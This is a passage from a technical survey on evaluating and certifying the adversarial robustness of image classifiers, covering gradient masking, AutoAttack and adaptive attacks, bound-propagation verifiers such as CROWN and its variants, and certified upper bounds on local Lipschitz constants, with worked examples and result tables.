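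- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as the staircase function. The remedy is BPDA, which Weng and colleagues later applied to CLEVER.
- Others change the input or the network at random, so a single gradient can be misleading. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
- Others run a long optimisation loop on the input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in new variables so that the gradients no longer have to pass through the loop.

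Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The six, tested without adversarial training, classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

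### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest that a search is failing:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that uses only the network's outputs succeeds more often than one that also uses its gradients.
- The attack does not reach 100% success when the perturbation can be arbitrarily large. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
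- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius does not increase the success rate.

A CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, shows the second sign. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the best gradient attack left a robust accuracy of 32.34%. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, lowered it to 20.44%.

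A network can pass all five checks and still have a small vulnerable region that no attack reached. A flat loss curve is even weaker evidence that the search has found the maximum. Durgule stopped at 20 steps because the loss had levelled off, but Croce and Hein found that when PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss often levels off well below the highest attainable value.

According to Durgule, the loss curve does not reliably rank networks either, but the comparison behind this claim is misleading because it uses different attack sizes for loss and accuracy. The average final losses of two adversarially trained networks, tested on small images of clothing, differed by only 0.052 at ε = 0.1, while their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are unsurprising. The gradient directions are more informative. Successive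 gradients were at first much less aligned in the network that was more robust at ε = 0.2, so steady gradients are not a sign of robustness.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack to remove the need to tune attacks by hand. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss divides the lead of the correct class over its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale of the scores cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one rival class at a time.
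- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation.
- Square Attack, which still works when the gradients are useless.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 networks trained for max-norm robustness, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin-based loss. Auto-PGD lowered each average by only about one percentage point.

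Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. This is fairly close to what their conjecture predicts, but the much larger drops for other networks show that the conjecture does not hold for networks with masked gradients.

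Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and work from the same year shows why it is not sufficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. The designers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

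### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the main tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to compare activation functions. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several radii on 1,024 validation images per network.

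Testing several radii is useful because robustness can disappear abruptly as the radius grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for training with a randomised one-step attack, which takes much less computation than training with PGD. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.17% at a radius of 8/255 and 0.00% at 12/255.

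Some papers also report the older checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests whether attacks become stronger with more iterations and a larger radius, and whether attacks with access to gradients beat those without. These results are evidence against masking, but they do not replace an attack designed for the new defence.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review with an accompanying testing tool, calls reliable evaluation of robustness "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that researchers overestimated the robustness of defences that clean the input with a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise in stages), because they used incorrect gradients and only one random cleaning per image.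 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly and gives limited protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

### High loss without steep gradients

Khromov and Singh tested whether the high-loss inputs found by attacks also have steep gradients, using six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD on each training image, with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and measured the largest gradient norm over all images before and after the attack. They also computed the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size. The width in the table is the number of channels in the first layer.

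| Width | Largest gradient norm, original images | Largest gradient norm, attacked images | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.29 | 139.54 | 118.21 |
| 7 | 633.68 | 658.03 | 507.00 |
| 10 | 756.37 | 739.00 | 601.16 |
| 20 | 172.15 | 173.07 | 140.54 |
| 30 | 123.61 | 129.13 | 102.74 |
| 40 | 106.35 | 102.14 | 86.84 |

The attack raised the largest gradient norm by at most 4.5% in three networks and lowered it in the other three. The ratios were 17% to 21% below the gradient norms at the original images. Similar attacks on test images greatly increased the loss.

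The loss can rise without any change in slope. In the running example, f rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at the edge of the square, but the gradient norm is 1 throughout. An attack can also move away from the steepest region. Maximising q from x = 0 leads to x = −1, where the slope has size 0.5, while the slope to the right of x = 0.5 is 2.5.

Khromov and Singh also suggest that gradients are largest near the boundaries between classes, where many training points lie. They trained a network on 45 two-dimensional points from three overlapping classes. The largest gradient norm at the training points was 135.8, compared with 144.2 over a million points covering the whole input region. If this also holds for images, an attack near the boundary can increase the gradient norm only slightly, and it may cross into a region where gradients are smaller.

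They conclude that the small improvement does not justify the computation the attack requires. This is reasonable for their purpose of tracking one Lipschitz constant over the whole dataset. The experiment is much less informative about local robustness, because each figure is a maximum over the training set. The local Lipschitz constant around an ordinary image could be ten times the gradient norm at that image without affecting the table, as long as it stayed below the value for the steepest image. The results also do not show that the lower bounds are close to the true constant, because the attack maximised the loss and never searched directly for steep gradients.

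## Bounding the output with interval bounds, CROWN and alpha-CROWN

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, covers the whole ball at once by computing with sets instead of the individual points that sampling and attacks use. It starts with a set that contains every allowed input. For each layer, it computes a set that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous set. The last set therefore contains every output the network can reach, and its ends are proved bounds on the output. The last set usually contains unreachable values too, because computers can only handle simple shapes such as boxes efficiently and the reachable values rarely form one, so the output may never come close to these bounds.

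### Interval propagation

The simplest version stores one interval for each neuron. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the lower end where the weight is negative. To find the lowest value, it takes the opposite ends. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole method takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

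The running example is f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 on the square of radius 1. Both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and −x1 lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the three intervals gives [−1, 5], while the true range is [0, 1].

To reach 5, both sums would have to equal 2 while x1 equals −1, but the first sum equals 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Intervals give the range of each neuron's values but not which inputs produce the extremes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same effect without any ReLU. The two sums add up to 2x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but adding their intervals gives [−4, 4].

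The excess compounds with depth. Suppose ten consecutive layers each replace a pair of numbers with their sum and difference. Two such layers double both numbers, so ten multiply them by 32. Interval propagation doubles the width at every layer, so its final range is 1,024 times as wide as the original, which is 32 times the true width.

### CROWN: two lines for each neuron

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the input. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, is so similar that later comparisons often list the two as one method. CROWN has four steps:

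1. Find a range [l, u] for the input z of each neuron. In the first hidden layer, z is a linear function of x, so its exact range is easy to compute. In later layers, treat the neuron as if it were the network's output and apply steps 2 to 4 to the layers before it.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two lines. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so neither case needs an approximation. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the chord u·(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line is α·z, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
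3. Substitute backward. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. For an upper bound, replace each activation that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. Then write each z in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the input x is left.
4. The result is a linear function a·x + b. Its largest value on the ball is a·x0 + b + ε·‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a. For a lower bound, swap the lines in step 3 and subtract the last term instead of adding it.

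CROWN sets α to 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the two lines. CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin, always made the lower line parallel to the chord. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN's certified radii are up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN also works for curved activations. For tanh over positive inputs, for example, a tangent lies above the curve and a chord below it.

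In the running example, both neurons have the range [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − x1 = 2

The x1 and x2 terms all cancel, which does not happen with interval bounds. The range is symmetric about 0, so lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 enclose the same area. Setting both slopes to 0 gives f ≥ −x1, and setting both to 1 gives f ≥ x1. Both bounds have a minimum of −1 on the square, so CROWN gives [−1, 2].

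### Why the bounds are valid

Induction over the layers proves that, for every input in the ball, each neuron's z lies in its computed range.

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's z is a linear function of the input, so step 4 gives its exact range and the claim holds. If the claim holds for all layers before layer k, then for any x in the ball, every earlier neuron's z lies in its computed range, where the two lines enclose the ReLU. For a neuron in layer k, replacing each activation with its upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative, cannot lower the weighted sum. Writing z in terms of the previous layer doesn't change the sum's value. The final linear function is therefore at least as large as the neuron's z at every x in the ball, so its maximum over the ball is a valid upper bound. The same argument with the lines swapped proves the lower bound.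 By induction, the claim holds for every layer up to the output.

The ranges must be proved, because the chord lies above the ReLU only inside the range. For the range [−2, 2], the chord at z = 3 is 2.5, but the ReLU is 3. Ranges estimated from samples are usually too narrow and would invalidate all bounds computed from them. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

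### Alpha-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. If z is positive, α·z is at most z, and if z is negative, α·z is at most 0. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. It uses gradient ascent on the slopes to raise the lower bound, clipping them to keep them between 0 and 1. A similar search lowers the upper bound. Since every setting gives a valid bound, the search can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

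With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound in the running example is

f ≥ α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2) − x1 = (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

and its minimum on the square is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. Starting from two slopes of 0, the bound is −1. Raising both to 1/4 gives −1/2, which is already a valid improvement, and raising both to 1/2 gives 0, the true minimum. Alpha-CROWN's range is therefore [0, 2]. Fast-Lin's parallel lines also have slope 1/2 here and give the same range without tuning, so CROWN's rule, though usually better, is not best for every network.

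The upper bound stays at 2. Both ReLUs have positive weights in f, so the upper bound uses only the chords, which have no adjustable slope. In deeper networks, adjusting the slopes of the ReLU lower bounds can also improve the upper bound, since these slopes affect the ranges computed for later neurons.

A linear program can use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once, which encloses each ReLU in a triangle. If the ranges are fixed, the best choice of slopes gives the same output bound as this linear program. But alpha-CROWN also tunes the slopes that determine the ranges, and narrower ranges give tighter chords. The linear program cannot tune the ranges, because treating them as unknowns would make it nonlinear. In one test by Xu and colleagues, alpha-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than a linear program built on untuned ranges. A linear program built on the tuned ranges was only slightly tighter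 than alpha-CROWN.

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) had tuned the lines a year earlier, in *Fastened CROWN*. They also proved that if every neuron has one fixed line above and one below, and all computations share these lines, then CROWN's answer is the optimum of the corresponding linear program, so a solver would not improve it.

### From output bounds to V and a certified radius

If a method proves that l ≤ f(x) ≤ u on the whole ball, then

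V ≤ max(u − f(x0), f(x0) − l)

In the running example, f(x0) = 0, so interval propagation proves V ≤ 5, while CROWN and alpha-CROWN both prove V ≤ 2. Alpha-CROWN's tuning did not improve the bound on V because the upper end of the output interval determines it, and tuning left that end unchanged. These bounds limit how far the output can move, but bounding L also requires bounds on the network's derivatives.

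The margin is the difference between two class scores, so one more linear layer can compute it. As with Lipschitz constants, it is best to certify a class by bounding the margin directly, because terms that both scores share then cancel.

Repeating the computation for different values of ε gives a certified radius. If the rival class has the constant score 3/4, the class at the origin is safe as long as the upper bound on f stays below 3/4. At radius ε, that bound is 5ε with intervals and 2ε with CROWN. The certified radius is therefore 0.15 with intervals and 0.375 with CROWN, which is half the true distance of 0.75.

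These methods can also bound functions that combine a network with other calculations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, uses it to bound the next state of a physical system that a network controls. The verifier accepts any function built from the elementary operations it supports, so it can bound f(x) − f(x0) in the same way.

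### Branch and bound, and beta-CROWN

In the running example, splitting only the first ReLU into cases does not lower the bound of 2. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x1 + x2 and needs no chord. The second still needs one, which gives f ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, and this bound reaches 2 at (1, 1). If x1 + x2 < 0, the first ReLU is zero and f ≤ 1 − (x1 + x2)/2, which reaches 2 at (−1, −1).

Splitting the second neuron as well gives four cases, in which f equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1. None of these exceeds 1 on the square. Every input belongs to one of the cases, so f ≤ 1, and this bound is the exact maximum.

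Branch and bound automates this procedure. It bounds each case, discards the cases where the bound is good enough, and splits another unstable neuron in the rest. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k cases, so verifiers try to split the neurons that will improve the bound most. They also use graphics processors to bound many cases at once.

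A verifier can split the input region instead. Dividing the square into four smaller squares lowers CROWN's upper bound to 1.5. Splitting suits networks with few inputs, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Plain CROWN ignores the conditions that define a case. When both neurons are active, f = x1, and the conditions imply x1 ≥ |x2|, so f cannot be negative. But CROWN minimises x1 over the whole square and returns −1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the conditions by means of multipliers β1, β2 ≥ 0. Both sums are non-negative in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the function:

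f = x1 ≥ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With both multipliers at 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which gives the correct minimum. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune them along with the slopes and stop early.

Multipliers can also reveal impossible cases. Suppose two neurons have the inputs x and x − 1, and a case requires x < 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. Adding β·x and subtracting β·(x − 1) raises the lower bound on f by β. Since β can be as large as we like, the bound can grow without limit, which proves that the case contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete because it cannot detect such contradictions. Their verifier called a linear programming solver when it could make no further progress. Beta-CROWN makes branch and bound complete without the solver.

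### Where the looseness comes from

Each unstable neuron adds an error. At z = 0, the ReLU is zero, but the chord has height −u·l/(u − l), which is 1 for the range [−2, 2]. At the origin, where f = 0, the errors from the two neurons add up to the whole upper bound of 2. If no neuron is unstable, CROWN is exact. For a ball of radius 1 around (3, 0), both neurons are always active, so f = x1 and CROWN returns the exact range [2, 4], while interval propagation gives [−2, 8].

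The error also depends on treating neurons separately. If z1 and z2 are the two sums, then f = (|z1| + |z2|)/2. On the square, |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2, so f never exceeds 1. But the separate ranges of z1 and z2 allow both |z1| and |z2| to be 2, which would make f equal to 2.

A larger radius widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable. CROWN is exact around (3, 0) up to a radius of 1.5, beyond which both neurons become unstable.

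In deep networks, loose ranges in one layer make the next layer's ranges even looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they split networks between two graphics processors and used interval propagation to compute some of the neurons' ranges, which reduced communication. The proved lower bounds on the outputs fell by up to 5.64 for a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 for one with six layers.

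### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much methods such as CROWN, DeepPoly and interval propagation could improve. These methods all enclose each ReLU in a convex shape without considering the other neurons in its layer. The tightest such shape is the triangle, so no method of this kind can beat a linear program that uses triangles throughout, including when computing every neuron's range. This limit also applies to alpha-CROWN. The linear programs that alpha-CROWN beat used ranges that took less computation. In the running example, the best linear program gives [0, 2], the same as alpha-CROWN.

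Computing this optimum for many networks took Salman and colleagues more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, in the max norm. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify within the given radius. PGD gives a lower bound on it, and the relaxations give upper bounds. The exact solver had up to an hour for each problem and left some undecided, so most of its results are ranges.

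| Training | Radius | PGD | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the true robust error is at most 13.48%, but the best linear program can only prove a bound of 26.41%. PGD is within 3.5 percentage points of the true value, so the gap comes from the loose relaxation rather than a weak attack.

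The last row shows the effect of certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss computed from the relaxation and so favours networks for which the relaxation is accurate. The best linear program is then within 3 points of the true value. However, the error on unperturbed images is 4.09%, compared with 2.05% after normal training.

Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the distances at which PGD succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for normally and adversarially trained digit classifiers, and 1.5 to 2 times for CIFAR-10 networks. They conclude that faster or better-tuned relaxations of single neurons will not close the gap.

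A verifier can get past the barrier by tightening the relaxation or splitting cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but bounds each ReLU as a function of the neuron's inputs instead of their weighted sum. In the running example, this replaces the first chord with 1 + min(x1, x2) and the second with 1 + min(x1, −x2). Both still equal 1 at the origin, so the upper bound remains 2. PRIMA bounds groups of neurons jointly, and beta-CROWN splits cases.

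Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods by verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD, which is an upper bound on verified accuracy.

| Convolutional network | CROWN or DeepPoly | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN with splitting | Upper bound from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
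| MNIST, CNN-A, adversarially trained | 1.0% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On CNN-A, CROWN took 0.1 seconds per image and beta-CROWN took 21 seconds. A semidefinite programming method took more than 20 hours per image and verified 43.4% of the images. CROWN can be almost useless on one network and nearly perfect on another, so a low verified accuracy may reflect the verifier's weakness more than the network's.

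### Speed and network size

In 2018, CROWN could certify a radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Exact solvers at the time could take several hours on a network with 300.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues used alpha-CROWN within branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks. Each task was to prove that small perturbations could not make the network predict one particular wrong class. On the deepest network, their verifier took 82 seconds on average and left 1.6% of tasks unfinished after an hour. A standard verifier that bounded each subproblem with a linear program took 2,855 seconds and left 54% unfinished. On the hardest tasks for the smallest network, alpha-CROWN was no faster than another method that ran on graphics processors. In 2021, beta-CROWN averaged 5.7 seconds on a set of 100 tasks for the deepest network, compared with 106 seconds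 for the alpha-CROWN verifier.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these methods, won the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the networks ranged from verifier test cases with as few as 100 parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. A network's inclusion does not mean it is easy to verify. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 tasks perturb a single pixel while others perturb all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers, which their designers had simplified for verification, had only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

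Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, try to reduce the number of cases. They fix each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, and record which other neurons this forces into one state. In the example with inputs x and x − 1, an active second neuron forces the first to be active too. The verifier can then discard any case that contradicts these rules before computing a bound.

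They added this to α,β-CROWN and tested it on convolutional networks, with 200 tasks per network. On TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs, the verifier proved 135 tasks, found counterexamples for 43 and reached the six-minute limit on 22. Without the new rules, it proved 131. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the rules cut the average number of cases from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. PGD found all the counterexamples in these tests before any splitting began.

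Davis and Wu report that their networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues list only 3.6 million for the competition's TinyImageNet network, so the sizes reported for such benchmarks may not be comparable.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes can take up far more memory than the network itself, because α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for each case it processes in parallel. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. A CIFAR-100 network with about 95 megabytes of weights needed more than 4 gigabytes for its slopes, even though alpha-CROWN proved the property without any splitting. Dividing the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory by 34–39% when CROWN ran alone on wide networks, but by almost nothing when the slopes took up most of the memory.

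## Certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant

Output bounds, such as those from alpha-CROWN, give an upper bound on V but not on L. Since L is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball, bounding it from above means finding a set that contains the gradient at every point of the ball and bounding the dual norm over that set. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient.

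The chain rule writes the Jacobian of a ReLU network with n layers as a product of matrices:

J = W_n · D_(n−1) · W_(n−1) · ... · D_1 · W_1

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix of ReLU derivatives, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The weights are constant across the ball, so the Jacobian changes only where a neuron switches. A first pass of bound propagation bounds each neuron's input, which fixes the derivative of every stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, the methods below allow any derivative between 0 and 1.

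### The product of layer norms

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and the matrices D never stretch anything, so

L ≤ ‖W_n‖ · ... · ‖W_1‖

This bound takes almost no time to compute. It ignores the ball entirely and holds for all inputs at once.

In the max norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the running example have norm 2, so their product is 4, and the skip connection adds 1. This gives the bound L ≤ 5, while the true value is 1.

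The product is exact only if every layer receives a vector that it stretches the most, which rarely happens. How loose the product is can depend on the norm. For the ten sum-and-difference layers of the previous section, the product in the max norm is 1,024, the same overestimate that interval propagation gives. In the Euclidean norm, each layer has norm √2, so the product is 32, which is the true factor.

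### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Fast-Lip (2018) and its successor RecurJac (2019) enclose each entry of the Jacobian over the ball in an interval. They start from the output weights, which are exact, and work back through the layers. At an unstable neuron, they multiply the entry by a derivative between 0 and 1, so the interval [2, 3] becomes [0, 3], and [−1, 2] stays the same. Then they multiply by the weights of the next layer back. In the max norm, the final bound is the sum of the largest absolute values in the entries' intervals. RecurJac improves on Fast-Lip by carrying linear expressions back through several layers wherever an entry's sign is known.

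In the running example, the gradient is (a1 + a2 − 1, a1 − a2), where a1 and a2 are derivatives between 0 and 1 instead of LipMIP's switches. Both entries lie in [−1, 1], so the certified bound is L ≤ 2, twice the true value.

Reaching 2 would require both entries to have an absolute value of 1. This cannot happen, because the first entry reaches 1 only if a1 and a2 are equal, and the second only if one is 1 and the other 0. The intervals treat the entries as independent, although both depend on the same two derivatives. Knowing which neurons can be active together would not help, because all four combinations occur in the square.

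### Propagating lines through the backward pass

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, treats the chain rule as extra layers of the network. Bound propagation can then handle the gradient in the same way as an output:

1. Compute the range of each neuron's input, as CROWN does.
2. Append the backward pass to the computation graph, with the norm of the Jacobian as the last node.
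3. Find a range for each intermediate Jacobian entry by treating it as the output.
4. Enclose each non-linear operation in the backward pass between two lines.
5. Substitute backward from the norm until only the output weights remain. These are known numbers, so the result is an upper bound on L.

The main non-linear operation is the product a·v of a ReLU derivative a and a Jacobian entry v. Suppose the neuron is unstable and v lies in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive. The product is then at most max(v, 0) and at least min(v, 0). The tightest lines around these two limits are

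l·(u − v)/(u − l) ≤ a·v ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l)

Shi and colleagues proved that every other valid line is looser at all points strictly inside the range, so the slopes need no tuning, unlike those of the lower lines in alpha-CROWN. The other non-linear operation is the absolute value in the norm, which the method bounds from above by a chord.

RecurJac is a looser special case because it uses the constants l and u instead of these lines whenever the sign of v is uncertain. If v lies in [−1.5, 1.5], the constants are 3 apart, but the lines are only 1.5 apart. The constants also remove v from the expression, so later terms cannot cancel. RecurJac does this even at most stable neurons, where a·v is already linear. For example, suppose two active neurons have entries v and −v, with v in [−1, 1], and both add to the same gradient entry with weight 1. Their contributions sum to zero, but RecurJac's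 intervals for them sum to [−2, 2]. The line method keeps v − v and returns 0.

On the running example, lines alone still give a bound of 2, because both gradient entries have the range [−1, 1], over which the chord of the absolute value is flat at 1. Splitting one neuron into its active and inactive cases fixes this. If the first neuron is active, the gradient is (a2, 1 − a2). Neither entry can be negative, so the chords are exact and the norm is a2 + 1 − a2 = 1. If the neuron is inactive, the gradient is (a2 − 1, −a2) and the norm is again 1. This proves L ≤ 1, which is the exact value. After the same split, intervals would still give 1 + 1 = 2, and so would CROWN's bound on the output.

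In a larger network, the method repeatedly takes the cases with the loosest bounds and splits a neuron in each. It chooses the neuron by the area between its two lines, multiplied by the weight with which the entry affects the bound. When time runs out, the method returns the largest bound among the remaining cases.

### How tight the bounds are

In their tests, Shi and colleagues measured changes in both the input and the output scores in the max norm. The smallest network in their main comparison had three layers, with 16 inputs and 32 neurons in each hidden layer. LipMIP, the exact method, gave L = 12.13 for a ball of radius 0.1. The line method gave 12.28 without splitting, RecurJac gave 12.38 and the product of layer norms gave 24.31.

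The differences are larger on the networks in the next table. The first two have the same design as the smallest one, but more neurons per layer. The MNIST figures are averages over 100 test images. LipMIP reached its time limit each time, so its values are upper bounds like the others.

| Method | Width 64 | Width 128 | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 33.02 | 49.39 | 3,257 | 80,240 |
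| LipMIP, stopped early | 102.64 | 456.89 | 14,219 | no bound |
| RecurJac | 20.25 | 47.23 | 1,091 | 12,515 |
| Lines, no splitting | 17.45 | 35.66 | 688 | 5,473 |
| Lines with splitting | 16.30 | 28.69 | 397 | 5,459 |

Splitting for up to a minute cut the bound by 42% on the fully connected MNIST network, which has 40 hidden neurons, but barely changed it on the convolutional network, which has about 9,000. LipMIP gives a looser bound than the layer product when it is stopped early, so an exact method is a poor source of quick bounds on networks where it cannot run to completion.

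The advantage of lines over intervals grows with depth. With eight layers of width 32, RecurJac's bound was 195, worse than the layer product of 181, while the line method gave 36 without splitting. With two layers, RecurJac gave 15.45, better than the line method's 16.00 before splitting, and the exact value was 15.42. The proof that RecurJac is a special case of the line method assumes that both start from the same derivative ranges, but the two programs may not.

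The tightness of a bound depends just as much on the radius. On the network of width 64, the line method without splitting was exact at radius 0.01, where L = 15.49. At radius 0.2, it gave 40.34, which is looser than the layer product of 33.02 even though the product covers all inputs. All these bounds are valid, so one can compute several and keep the smallest.

Bounds on individual Jacobian entries can also prove that an output always rises or always falls with a particular input. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They varied one feature over its full range and held the others fixed. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours. They proved the same of age for 40 people, compared with 32 using RecurJac.

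### What a bound of a million certifies

On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the line method's average bound was about 1.05 million. RecurJac's relaxation gave 12.5 million and the layer product gave 365 million, so the method is a large improvement, but the resulting certificate is almost useless. If each score changes by at most L times the distance, the margin between two scores changes by at most twice as much. With a margin of 10, the certified radius is

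10 / (2 × 1,050,000) ≈ 0.000005

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of one shade in an 8-bit image is 1/255, about 800 times this radius. Certifying such a change would require a margin above 8,200. Bounding L for the margin itself could improve the result, but removing the factor of two would still leave the radius far too small to cover one shade.

Direct output bounds can certify much more than Lipschitz bounds, partly because the margin rarely falls at its steepest rate all the way, and partly because a slightly unstable neuron affects the two kinds of bound very differently. In the running example, CROWN's output bounds around (3, 0) and the bound L ≤ 1 are both exact up to a radius of 1.5.

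At radius 1.51, each neuron's input ranges from −0.02 to 6.02. The chord is never more than 0.02 above the ReLU, so CROWN still proves V ≤ 1.52, close to the true value of 1.51. But each derivative can now be anything from 0 to 1, so the bound on L rises from 1 to 2, and multiplying that bound by the radius gives only V ≤ 3.02. A deep network can have thousands of slightly unstable neurons, and each adds the full uncertainty about its derivative to the bound on L.

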